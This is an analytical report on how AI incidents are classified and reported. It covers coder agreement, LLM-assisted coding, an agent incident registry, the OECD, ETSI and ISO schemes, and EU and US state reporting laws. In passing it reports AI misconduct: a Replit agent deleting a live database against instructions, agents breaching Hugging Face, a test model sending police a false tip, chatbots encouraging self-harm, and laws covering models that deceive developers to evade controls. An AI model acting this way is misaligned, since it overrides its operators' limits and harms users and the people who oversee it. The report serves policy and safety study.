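Coders agreed least on some of the most important distinctions. They had trouble separating "violation of contextual norms" from "governance or regulatory noncompliance". An example of the first is Snap's chatbot discussing unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and an example of the second is Amazon keeping children's voice recordings after their parents asked it to delete them. A company can easily do both at once. The two codes account for 398 and 227 incidents, or 47% of the total, so the ranking of causes depends heavily on how coders separate them.

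Existing harm codes weren't detailed enough to describe what happened to children, so Jiao and colleagues kept most of the structure of general taxonomies but added subtypes such as sexualisation, sexual exploitation, compulsive use and dependency. The general category "representation, dignity and social identity" has 475 incidents, and its name gives little indication that 447 of them are sexualisation or sexual exploitation. In one, students in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to make fake nude pictures of their classmates.

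This is another common core with extensions, but the extension is defined by who is harmed rather than by sector. Children come to harm through schools, toys, social networks and companion apps, so separate lists for education and consumer products could each miss part of the pattern.

A 14-year-old boy died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. Jiao and colleagues coded the harm by its outcome, as loss of life under physical harm. Their scheme lists "self-harm" under psychological harm, so a search for that code would miss one of the best-known cases of its kind. They mention the same case elsewhere as an example of psychological harm, which suggests that the choice wasn't obvious to them.

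### Checking the automated coder

A language model can classify thousands of incidents and reclassify them all whenever the taxonomy changes, which would keep old and new figures comparable. This depends on how well the model classifies them. Mylius's early spot-checks suggested that for about 20% of incidents, the model's severity rating was one or two points away from a human's, on a scale with only a few levels.

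MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more careful check. Two experts independently coded ten incidents on five taxonomies, then reached a consensus. The team compared eight language models' answers with that consensus, using the agreement between the experts' independent answers as the standard. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, eventually matched or exceeded that standard on all five taxonomies.

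That standard was low for severity. The experts' weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was only 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act. The comparison also favours the models, because the experts built the consensus from their own answers and each would probably be closer to it than to the other expert. A fairer standard would be how well each expert matched a consensus reached by other people.

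The result for risk levels needs particular caution. At first, four of the eight models agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. The team then tried five clarifications to the instructions, singly and together, and reported the version that worked best on the same ten incidents. It plans a larger study in which it will hold back some incidents for testing.

Models did best on the MIT causal taxonomy, but this may be partly because it is easy to apply. The score was the simple percentage of matching answers. In the wider database, 958 of 988 incidents are "post-deployment", so a coder who always gave that answer would be right about timing in 97% of cases.

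Newer models may well classify incidents more consistently, but researchers can't use them to show that a severity scale works while the experts who supply the correct answers disagree on what those answers are.

### Asking a precise question

Raw incident counts also depend on how often people report incidents and how much a technology is used, so even perfect coding wouldn't show whether the technology was becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues suggest starting with a question rather than a category. The question must name a subject at risk, an opportunity for harm, a risk event to count and a timeframe (SORT). They chose this approach partly because their interviews with 42 professionals revealed no common way of describing incidents. Different organizations, such as a bank and a charity, can use the same records to answer their own questions.

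One of their questions concerns chatbots and self-harm:

- **Subject:** conversations between US users and chatbots.
- **Opportunity:** the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm.
- **Risk event:** the chatbot encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them.
- **Timeframe:** a calendar year, here 2024 compared with 2025.

The researchers use a language model to search the database for matching incidents. They tested it by comparing its decisions with those of several human raters. An incident was a full match if both its subject and its risk event fit the question. The table gives average kappas for this question and for one about injuries involving self-driving cars.

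| Question and decision | Between humans | Between model and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars: subject | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Self-driving cars: risk event | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Self-driving cars: full match | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chatbots: subject | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Chatbots: risk event | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Chatbots: full match | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The model did at least as well as the humans on full matches, but only three people rated the car incidents and four the chatbot ones. That gives three pairs of humans and three pairs that include the model for the car incidents, and six and four for the chatbot incidents. One pair agreed perfectly, and the researchers suspect the rater may have seen the model's answers. They call the exercise a sanity check, which seems right. The human figures are more useful as a warning, because raters often disagreed about whether an incident matched even when the question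 was very specific.

The number of matching records in the database rose from two to twelve. To find out what had happened to the risk, the researchers estimated exposure and harm separately:

1. They estimated that US chatbot users grew from about 34 million a week in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying this share to all chatbots gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
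3. From OpenAI's tests, they estimated that chatbots responded badly in 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that. This gave about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

The harm per relevant conversation was therefore

$$\frac{2.4}{4} = 0.60 \text{ in 2024}, \qquad \frac{4}{12} \approx 0.33 \text{ in 2025}$$

The records rose sixfold, the estimated harm rose by about two-thirds, and the harm per conversation fell by almost half. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", meaning that each use is safer while total use grows. The estimated number of harmful conversations still rose by 1.6 million a year.

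The fall in the rate is based on less evidence than the three steps suggest. The same estimate of conversations appears in the numerator and denominator of each fraction, so it largely cancels out, leaving mainly the share of bad responses. That share comes from one company's tests of its own models on deliberately challenging conversations. If other companies' chatbots improved more slowly, the real rate fell by less. The researchers' own simulation gave the "mitigating" label a probability of only 59%.

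The answer for self-driving cars is firmer, with a probability of 91%. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven more than tripled, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The crash figures came from NHTSA, the road regulator, and the mileage came from the industry. The method produced no answer to two other questions, about AI-assisted cyberattacks on banks and deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose their attempts. Good answers to a general question still depended on a sector or company having collected the right data.

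### A specialist registry for agents

*The Agent Incident Registry* describes a narrower approach, in which every record must have a quotation from a source and fields for the agent's role in the event, how independently it was acting, what it could do with its tools, how the event started, and what happened to any safeguards. If the information isn't in the source, the coder must mark the field as unknown. The AI Incident Database has some of this information in its optional CSET and GMF labels, and the OECD's monitor mostly leaves it in the text.

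The registry had 487 records by September 2026. It separates realised harm, which happened, from demonstrated harm, which somebody showed was possible. In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions not to change anything. The registry counts that harm as realised. It counts EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, as demonstrated because nobody documented a loss to a customer.

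Overall, 184 records (38%) involve realised harm, but this percentage is a poor measure of how dangerous agents are. Harm was realised in 179 of the 202 records of attacks seen in the wild and failures without an attacker, but in only five of the 285 records of flaws that researchers disclosed or demonstrated. If researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the overall percentage would fall even if agents caused the same amount of damage.

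Ninety-two of the failures had no attacker, and 87 of those did real harm. The registry's makers compared this with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. An agent could pass all of them and still delete a database unprompted, as the Replit agent did. The registry made this gap easy to see because it records how each event started. That field is specific to a technology rather than a sector, so a hospital and a bank could both use it.

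Making a field compulsory doesn't supply missing information. The access level of the agent's tools is unknown in all 487 records, and in 390 the sources don't give the outcome of safeguards. In 113 records, the start of the event falls under "other". The registry also has no measure of coder agreement, because the second reviewer could see the first one's labels. Its makers disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents.

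The registry is detailed partly because its scope is narrower. It excludes conventional systems that determine eligibility, so it does not cover the Dutch benefits scandal.

### Many databases that share their data

McGregor argued in May 2026 that no single collection can handle AI, because AI can do, or help people do, almost anything. McGregor's alternative is many databases, run by many organisations for many purposes, "all sharing their data". McGregor also advises people to specify which type of incident they mean, and distinguishes attacks on AI systems, deliberate misuse, and accidents.

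One reason to separate security flaws from accidents is that companies have different incentives to report them. Companies already cooperate on security, since a flaw in one product often threatens others. They are much warier of sharing accident records, which can help engineers but can also be used in lawsuits. A single database would have to persuade companies to report both on the same terms.

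The three types still overlap. McGregor notes that if a company's model isn't supposed to fulfil a harmful request and does so anyway, the misuse is also a security incident. The same deepfake could therefore belong in one database or two, depending on the rules of the company whose model produced it.

Hoffmann and Frase raised the main objection to this approach in 2023. Separate trackers define harm differently and collect different details, so their totals differ and their data may not be compatible. Two groups could then make conflicting recommendations without being able to tell why. Hoffmann and Frase propose a common framework that each organisation can adapt if it documents its changes. The MIT severity scale is a modest success for this idea, since it started from CSET's categories and added three.

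Recent projects show that databases can be combined without a common taxonomy, but that it takes a lot of work. Jiao and colleagues drew on three collections and had to recode all 1,331 incidents. The agent registry's curator started with 602 candidate records from 17 kinds of source and checked every proposed link by hand to find 115 duplicates. A language model could now do much of the recoding if the databases kept the original reports. Finding duplicates would be easier if every database used the same number for the same incident.

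The image model's three failures, however, are separate incidents, so a shared incident number wouldn't connect them. The AI Incident Database has proposed grouping "variants", which share a cause, a system and a similar kind of harm. The missed tumour and the locked bank accounts share a cause and a system but are different kinds of harm, so a search for variants of one wouldn't find the other.

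## The OECD common reporting framework and the standards built on it

Databases can share data more easily if they record the same things. In February 2025 the OECD proposed a list of fields for every AI incident report. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) offers the list as a benchmark for all countries and sectors, which makes it the main attempt so far at a domain-agnostic scheme. The framework is mostly a record format, but several fields come with their own lists of categories. Countries would use it alongside their existing reporting systems.

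### What the OECD counts as an incident

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The definition lists four kinds of harm: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment.

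The words "development" and "indirectly" make the definition very broad. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, criticise AIAAIC, a collection of AI harms and controversies, for including smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre, because they say no AI application caused it. They also doubt that a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft fits the OECD's definition. But the definition mentions intellectual property and covers development, so training a model on articles would count if it broke the law. The smog is a harder case. Pollution from powering AI could be indirect harm to the environment, but editors who accept the definition could still disagree about whether it counts.

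The OECD applies the definition in its AI Incidents Monitor, which finds incidents in news reports. The monitor is mostly automated and added about 330 reports a month in 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Perset and colleagues planned to open the monitor to public submissions, partly to test the new framework.

### From 88 criteria to 29

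The OECD team started with four sources: the AI Incident Database and the OECD's own AI system classification framework, product recalls portal, and incident monitor. By the OECD's counts, these contain 168 criteria in total. The team grouped 88 criteria, presumably those left after merging duplicates, into eight dimensions and then kept 29 criteria.

| Dimension | Candidates | Kept | Examples of what remains |
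|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 14 | 9 | Title, description, date, AI system's name and version |
| Harm details | 17 | 4 | Severity, type of harm |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 | Who was affected |
| Economic context | 11 | 4 | Industry, breadth of deployment |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 | Link to training data |
| AI model | 15 | 3 | Link to the model, interaction of several AI systems |
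| Task and output | 5 | 2 | Task, level of autonomy |
| Other information | 6 | 3 | Action taken, steps to reproduce the incident |

The team included ten of the framework's 29 criteria, among them country and sector, because at least three of the four sources had them. It added the other 19, the "complementary" criteria, because it thought they provided essential information. About two-thirds of the framework therefore rests on the team's judgement.

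The count is also weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because three of the four sources belong to the OECD and a criterion could qualify without appearing in any outside scheme. The recall portal covers products in general, so there is no reason for it to include fields about AI models. A field specific to AI would therefore need to appear in all three other sources to qualify.

None of the four sources was a drug safety, aviation or software vulnerability scheme. The 29 criteria omit several things that schemes in such fields record. ICAO's accident categories and the medical device codes both separate "other" from "unknown", but the OECD's lists offer only "other". The device codes also separate the problem people first saw from the cause an investigation later found. The aviation reporting form includes a question about how someone noticed the problem. For an AI system, the answer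 would show whether a person or an automatic check caught the mistake. The OECD framework has no field for any of this, although a reporter could put it in the description.

It also lacks an identification number that databases could share, although CVE's experience suggests this would be one of the most useful things to have in common.

The framework also does not measure exposure. Its closest field is breadth of deployment, which ranges from a pilot project to use across several sectors or countries. This may help a reader judge how many people a fault could reach, but it does not allow anyone to calculate a rate.

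The team cut technical criteria the most. It kept four of the 25 candidate criteria about data and models (16%), compared with 25 of the other 63 (40%). One of those four covers usage rights, such as whether the software is open source, which does little to explain why something failed. Cutting technical criteria was reasonable for a form that anyone can fill in, because a patient or a bank customer can describe the harm but probably can't describe the training data.

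### Seven compulsory fields

Only seven fields are required: the title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, details of the person submitting the report, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The date, country, industry, and AI system's name are optional.

Not requiring the product's name is the most harmful of these choices, because drug regulators rely on product names to screen reports without cause codes. A valid OECD report could describe a missed tumour and include a newspaper article without identifying the software. The OECD's choice is partly defensible, because a rejected job applicant may not know which product processed the application. Perset and colleagues also allow anyone who builds a reporting form to make more fields compulsory. A company reporting on its own product knows the name, so its form should require it.

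The form requires submitters to say whether they work for the developer, use the system, were affected by the incident, or have some other connection to it. This is a good requirement because it lets readers check who is making the claim. What reporters can see probably affects the causes they name, as in the Australian and American reports on hospital computers.

The lists for harm look usable in most sectors. The types are physical, psychological, reputational, economic or property, environmental, public interest or critical infrastructure, human or fundamental rights, and "other". The severity list is more awkward because it combines whether harm happened with how bad it was or could have been. Its levels are "hazard", "serious hazard", "incident", "serious incident" and "disaster", so someone who wants all the events that could have killed people has to search for serious hazards as well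 as serious incidents and disasters.

### Recording how the AI was involved

The main field about cause offers six possible links between the AI system and the incident, plus "other". The table gives the OECD's examples and applies each link to the X-ray software that missed a tumour.

| Link | OECD's example | Does it fit the missed tumour? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | A self-driving car misreads road signals and crashes | Yes, the software gave a wrong answer |
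| Contributing factor | A traffic system adds to congestion during an emergency | Yes, if the doctor's haste was the main cause |
| Failure to act | A fraud detector doesn't flag suspicious payments | Yes, the software didn't flag the tumour |
| Overreliance and intentional misuse | A doctor accepts a wrong treatment; someone uses facial recognition to watch people without consent | Yes, if the doctor relied on the software too much |
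| Human error | A data scientist trains a model on flawed data | Yes, the developer used mostly sharp pictures |
| Failure to comply with legal frameworks | A system violates data protection law | Only if someone broke a rule |

Five of the six links could apply to a missed tumour. Reporters may select several, and Perset and colleagues say that the categories overlap and aren't exhaustive. But two people could follow the instructions and still describe the same missed tumour with completely different selections.

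This happens because the list mixes several kinds of information. "Direct cause" and "contributing factor" describe how much the AI system mattered. "Failure to act" describes what the system did, "human error" identifies who made a mistake, and the last link is a legal judgement. Separate facets would let a coder record each kind of information without having to choose only one.

The OECD also classes the first three links as direct involvement and the others as indirect. The distinction depends on how far back the coder traces the cause. If a model gives wrong predictions because of flawed training data, it has produced an erroneous output, which the OECD describes as a direct cause. But flawed training data is also the OECD's example of developer error. Coders face a similar problem when they choose between "human" and "AI" in the MIT causal taxonomy.

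"Overreliance and intentional misuse" is the weakest category because it groups a doctor who trusts an AI system too much with someone who deliberately uses one to spy on people. Better training or a clearer on-screen warning may help the doctor but would not stop the spy. A count of incidents in this category would be almost useless for deciding what to do unless someone reread the incident descriptions and separated the two kinds.

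Four optional checkboxes cover other possible causes: unintended or wrongful use, the training data, the AI model, and the interaction of several AI systems. Anyone who ticks a box can add a short explanation. If all three reports on the faulty image model ticked "training data" and mentioned the lack of blurred pictures, a text search could connect them. However, a blank box could mean either that the training data was fine or that the reporter did not know. A choice of "yes", "no" and "unknown" would remove this ambiguity with almost no extra effort.

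Perset and colleagues report no test of whether different people would fill in these fields the same way. The monitor may not provide such a test soon either. ETSI, a European standards body, cites a February 2026 link to the monitor that contains search settings for harm, industry, task and level of autonomy, among others, but not for cause.

### Is it better to agree early?

The OECD argues for acting now because countries are starting to set up reporting schemes, and aligning them afterwards would be "costly and inefficient". It does not estimate the cost, but the effort American hospitals and AI researchers had to put into converting old records supports its argument.

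People who agree on categories early may do so before they understand the failures. Magrabi's list of hospital computer problems soon needed new types, and AI is changing faster than hospital computers were. This is a good reason to agree early on fields such as the system's name and version, but to wait before fixing a list of causes. A country that adds a useful cause category in 2028 can apply it to older reports if their descriptions contain enough detail.

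The OECD seems to accept part of this. Perset and colleagues say additional guidelines may help in particular contexts, for instance to obtain information about causes from "specific actors with privileged access". They don't present the 29 criteria as enough to explain every failure. The framework provides a shared outline, and someone with access to the logs or the training data would have to supply the rest.

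They also encouraged national authorities to try the framework. An international standards project was under way by July 2025, before any trials could have shown much.

### ETSI's directory and common container

ETSI published its version, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1*, in March 2026. It sets up a directory based on GCVE, the decentralised alternative to CVE. The directory lists resources, not individual incidents. Each entry must give the resource's name, type (such as a database or a technical specification), address and a contact. Anyone can host their own copy of the directory, add to it and synchronise it with others.

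Listing databases in a directory makes them easier to find, but it doesn't make their contents compatible. A hospital database and a bank regulator's database could both appear in the directory without sharing a single field. ETSI's example directory has only three complete entries, all for ETSI's own material, and one of them has a placeholder for part of its address.

While preparing the specification, ETSI found a basic split between the information people need for AI safety and the information they need for AI security. It also identified three groups of users: independent collectors of incidents, governments with their own databases, and companies that handle vulnerabilities in their AI products. ETSI therefore uses several "containers", or record formats, that the directory can point to. Part 2 is a common container, and ETSI lists a security container as Part 3.

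That is a significant concession from a body trying to build a common approach. Security staff may need to know how an attacker got in and which versions are vulnerable, while a safety investigator may care more about how a doctor used a correctly functioning tool. Separate containers can serve both, but an event such as a hidden instruction that makes an agent delete files may need two records, which somebody has to link.

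ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) defines a common container that turns the OECD's 29 criteria into data fields and adds a field for the format version. The container keeps the OECD's mandatory fields and copies its six causal links with slightly different wording. Software could then exchange reports without a person retyping them.

The copying introduced some differences:

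- The OECD's severity list ends with "disaster". ETSI's list leaves it out and includes "incident" twice.
- The OECD has a single harm type for "public interest/critical infrastructure", and ETSI splits it in two.
- ETSI's list of tasks has no "content generation", so a program that makes deepfakes would have to go under free text or a poorly fitting task.

These are probably mistakes, since ETSI reprints the OECD's full table at the back of the same document. They still affect data comparisons, because a database that follows ETSI's list would record no disasters even if some occurred.

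The specification's machine-readable template, which software should use to check records, also has errors. It is missing several commas, so a standard program would reject it. Even with the commas restored, it would accept only one causal link per incident, although the text allows several. ETSI can correct these errors in a new version, but they are a warning that two organisations can adopt the same framework and still produce records that don't match.

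ETSI also defines an identifier for AI incidents in its list of terms, but the common container has no field for it. Adding one would be a small change with a large benefit, because users could then match records of the same event across independent databases.

### ISO/IEC 25870

In spring 2025, the OECD presented its framework to the committee that writes AI standards for ISO and the IEC, two international standards bodies, and asked the committee to turn it into a standard. Garris, who edits the resulting standard, describes it in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*. In May 2026 it was a working draft with 36 data elements in five categories: administrative information, the incident, the AI system, incident analysis, and other information. The incident category is the largest and describes the harm.

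In June 2026, ISO still listed *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Data elements for reporting AI system incidents* as a working draft, the first of five stages, with a target publication date of 19 October 2027. Countries and companies designing forms before then will have to rely on the OECD's version, ETSI's, or a draft that could change.

The draft leaves governments to decide which incidents must be reported and by whom, who receives the reports, and how to run a database. This should make agreement easier, since countries can use the same description of an incident even if only some of them require a report.

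The ISO working draft defines an incident more broadly than the OECD does. BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Common reporting framework for AI incidents*, a record of the original proposal, limits the scope to incidents "that have occurred". The working draft covers any event associated with an AI system that "results or can result in harm", including near misses, which the OECD classes as hazards. Reports can still be compared, because the OECD's compulsory severity field separates hazards from harm, but a total count of "AI incidents" would include near misses only under ISO's definition.

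The ISO project has also looked at some of the schemes the OECD left out. Garris lists CVE, the FDA's medical device database and reporting forms, the EU's device rules, a US form for unsafe consumer products, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The list does not yet include aviation, road safety or banking schemes. The project aims to add to sector schemes by describing the AI system and the harm more fully, and to stay compatible with the OECD framework.

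This is a more convincing plan than replacing every sector's form. The makers of the X-ray software could keep using device codes and add the ISO elements, and the bank could add the same elements to its report of an IT failure. But if the standard keeps OECD categories such as "overreliance and intentional misuse" so that old records still fit, it will also keep their ambiguity.

### A sector extension for telecommunications

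Telecommunications shows what a sector might want to add to a common framework. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) argues that general definitions miss many of the sector's failures. One of its examples, from an industry group called the O-RAN Alliance, concerns software that steers a mobile network's radio signals towards users. The developer might collect training data mostly from people along one diagonal path across a square area, then test the software on data from the same path. The software would pass the test, but everyone away from the path could get worse service, and the operator's normal checks wouldn't reveal it.

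A security or privacy regulator may never hear about an AI incident in which nobody attacked the network or leaked personal data. Examples include software that reboots part of a network at the busiest time of day, or that puts the wrong customers first when restoring service after an outage.

Agarwal and Nene say that both the OECD's and the EU's definitions set the threshold too high for such cases. This criticism is fair for the EU's definition, which requires a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, but less so for the OECD's, which requires only a disruption and also covers harm to communities. The bad signal might qualify under the OECD's definition, although a slightly slower connection would be doubtful.

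Agarwal and Nene's earlier paper proposes a general record format and a specialised taxonomy for telecommunications, energy and similar infrastructure. The format has 30 fields, four of which hold private details about the submitter. They find that neither AIAAIC nor the AI Incident Database has fields for severity or cause, but their comparison covers only the AI Incident Database's basic fields. That database's optional taxonomies record technical failures and details of harm, but only for incidents that someone has coded.

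The special taxonomy has six types of incident, six types of affected system, four levels of severity, four causes and eight kinds of harm. Most of its sector-specific detail is in the types of affected system, which include core networks, base stations and smart meters. The four causes are AI misconfiguration, predictive maintenance error, security vulnerability and human-related AI errors. A hospital or a bank could use these causes unchanged, except for predictive maintenance error, which could also apply to factories and airlines.

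The taxonomy doesn't show that telecommunications needs its own causes. The diagonal path is a problem of unrepresentative training data, like the image model's sharp pictures. An engineer needs telecommunications knowledge to find it, because the evidence is in measurements of signal quality at different locations. But a general code for training data would fit the problem better than any of the four causes, the closest of which is "human-related AI errors".

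The taxonomy changes parts that sectors could share, so it isn't a pure extension either. It rates severity from "low" to "critical", and its examples of "critical" include a major nationwide outage. If an AI system brought down a country's phone network for two hours before engineers restored it, the outage would be "critical" in this telecommunications scheme. Under the definition of a serious incident that ETSI uses, the disruption would have to be irreversible, so the same outage might be an ordinary incident unless it caused some other serious harm. A crosswalk that translated "critical" as "serious incident" would misclassify this outage.

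Agarwal and Nene report no trial in which people coded incidents with the taxonomy. India nevertheless announced an official standard with a very similar title in April 2026 (Gazette of India, 2026), issued by the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, where Agarwal works. The notice doesn't itself require anyone to report incidents. When the standard was still a draft, Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure* said that the centre planned to extend it to other sectors and promote it through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications.

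ITU's *Schema and Taxonomy for AI Incident Databases in Integrated Broadband Cable Networks* describes a narrower draft scheme, covering failures such as poor service, bad personalisation and flaws in the systems that restrict access to paid channels. Agarwal is one of its three editors, who intend it to work with the OECD and ISO/IEC schemes. The draft was under study in January 2026, and India's communications ministry proposed changes in June, according to ITU (2026).

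Cable operators may well have failures that mobile operators don't, but the draft also includes its own taxonomy of harms, which sectors should find the easiest part to share. If every branch of an industry writes its own harm taxonomy, branches will use their own categories instead of the common core. The rule for medical devices, that every added term must fit under a common one, is better.

### Machine-readable links between schemes

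Where schemes already differ, a crosswalk works only if their categories match. A crosswalk from the OECD's list to the MIT causal taxonomy, for example, would fail on the OECD category "overreliance and intentional misuse". A doctor who trusts an AI system too much belongs under "unintentional" in the MIT taxonomy, and a spy who misuses one belongs under "intentional", so software would have to use the incident description to choose between them.

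An ontology defines concepts and the relations between them in a form that software can search. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) presents two that work together. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) has 56 general concepts, such as "AI system", "risk source" and "impact". The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) supplies more specific terms, including 118 purposes of AI systems and 44 sources of risk. Both take their terms mainly from the EU's AI Act and ISO standards. Neither translates one incident scheme into another, but they could be used as a shared vocabulary for doing so.

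AIRO can record a chain of events that a list of causes would break up. It separates the source of a risk, its direct consequence, and its impact on people. One case Golpayegani and colleagues model is VioGén, a system Spanish police use to estimate whether a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. Victims answer a questionnaire, and unclear questions or bad timing can make the estimate too low. Officers can raise the score, but an outside audit found they mostly accepted it. In the OECD's list, a coder could tick "contributing factor", "overreliance" and "human error" without showing how they were connected. A graph can connect the poor answers to the low score, and the low score to the lack of police protection.

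There is little evidence that this works in practice. Golpayegani and colleagues modelled an Uber identity check that repeatedly failed to recognise some drivers, an invented program for supervising exams, and VioGén. They say the paper doesn't apply the ontologies in real-world settings. Their quality checks tested properties such as logical consistency, which can't show whether two people would model the same incident the same way.

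Other groups have used the ontologies, however. Golpayegani and colleagues examined 63 works that cited their earlier paper on AIRO and 58 that cited the one on VAIR. Of these, 22 reused AIRO and eight reused VAIR, while many of the rest cited them only as related work or background. IBM researchers built on AIRO in a tool for managing AI risks. The use closest to incident reporting was at Nokia Bell Labs, where researchers put definitions from both ontologies into instructions for language models that analyse harm in AI incidents. This reuse shows that people find the vocabulary useful, but it isn't a test of whether sectors can exchange reports with it.

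AIRO can attach a risk to a component as well as to a whole AI system, which would suit the faulty image model well. The clinic's X-ray software, the car and the banking app could each point to the same image model, and a single query could retrieve all three, even if their cause codes differed. This would require all three companies to know which model they had bought and to record it under the same identifier.

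## Reporting laws: the EU AI Act, sector rules and US state laws

The OECD, ETSI and ISO schemes describe what a report should contain, but none requires anyone to file one. Reporting laws do, and they have to set a threshold, a deadline and a recipient. They can leave most of the categories unspecified, so several laws could in principle use the same taxonomy.

### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

Article 73 covers "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in products that already need safety approval. The provider, usually the developer, must report serious incidents to the authority that supervises the market in the country where they happened. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

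- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it finds a causal link to the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or for a "widespread infringement", which harms people in several member states. The first report can be incomplete. The provider then has to investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that might obscure the cause.

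The Act therefore lists a few harms but no causes, so a common set of cause codes would not conflict with it.

Article 73 of the AI Act leaves most incidents in regulated sectors to other laws. Under the Act, makers of medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights. They report injuries and deaths under device law. The same limit applies to the high-risk uses listed in the Act if the provider already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law. Cars are almost entirely outside the Act because they have their own approval rules.

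These exceptions would exclude nearly all of the faulty image model's failures. The missed tumour would be reported to the device regulator, and the car crash would fall outside Article 73. The banking app probably wouldn't count as high-risk, because the Act's list leaves out systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity. If the X-ray software missed tumours mainly in one ethnic group, its maker might have to report the same cases to two authorities, as discrimination under the AI Act and as medical harm under device law.

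Breaches of fundamental rights are also the hardest of the four outcomes to recognise. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that someone would first have to list all the relevant obligations, decide what breaches each one, and work out what a breach looks like in a developer's data. For example, a device maker can usually tell that a patient has died, but may not know that its device's error rate differs between groups.

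The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025, and said it wanted them to fit with international schemes such as the OECD's. The Article 73 reporting duty was to start on 2 August 2026. The EU has since moved to postpone the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, so providers will probably file few reports under Article 73 before then.

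### One breach under several laws

Under a separate duty, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*).

California's SB 53 is also aimed at developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", models. It covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that leads to physical harm
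- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state asks only for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, so almost any taxonomy could be added to the form.

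New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. According to Fischer and Presta, they shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition as California. The three states therefore have roughly the same reporting threshold but no common detailed taxonomy.

The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows how much depends on that threshold.

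| Rule | Where the breach stood |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Below the reporting threshold, according to state officials |
| New York and Illinois laws | Not yet in force, and the definition is much the same |
| EU duty for general-purpose models | OpenAI notified the AI Office, but may not have had to |
| US federal guidance on control incidents | Seems to fit the definition, but the guidance is voluntary and came out later |

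Fischer and Presta explain that the breach arguably wasn't a "serious incident" that had to be reported under EU law, because it killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure and did no serious harm to property. Under Commission guidance, cybersecurity breaches can count, but the guidance isn't binding. The AI Office nevertheless found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and began looking into the incident.

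OpenAI didn't report another incident, involving the software library RubyGems, and hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about its agents' breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* attributes this at least partly to uncertainty about what the law covers, and recommends that authorities interpret the reporting duty in light of its purpose. A better list of causes wouldn't resolve this uncertainty, because people could agree on exactly what the agents did and still disagree about whether OpenAI had to report it.

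Deadlines can also speed up reporting less than they appear to, because they usually start when the company discovers the incident. In an example from Hoefer, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Even a deadline of 24 hours from discovery would have left most of that delay in place.

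Laws for frontier developers also miss incidents that those developers can't see. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticise the RAISE Act for defining its scope by the money and computing power used in training. They cite researchers at the University of Toronto who showed that freely available models running on local machines could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of such a model may never learn how it was used. Matias and Zhang would take account of an agent's autonomy, tools and setting, and extend reporting to the companies that deploy models.

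Their claim that no standards exist for AI incidents goes too far, since ETSI published a specification in March 2026. But none of these state laws requires anyone to use it.

### A crash form for one use of AI

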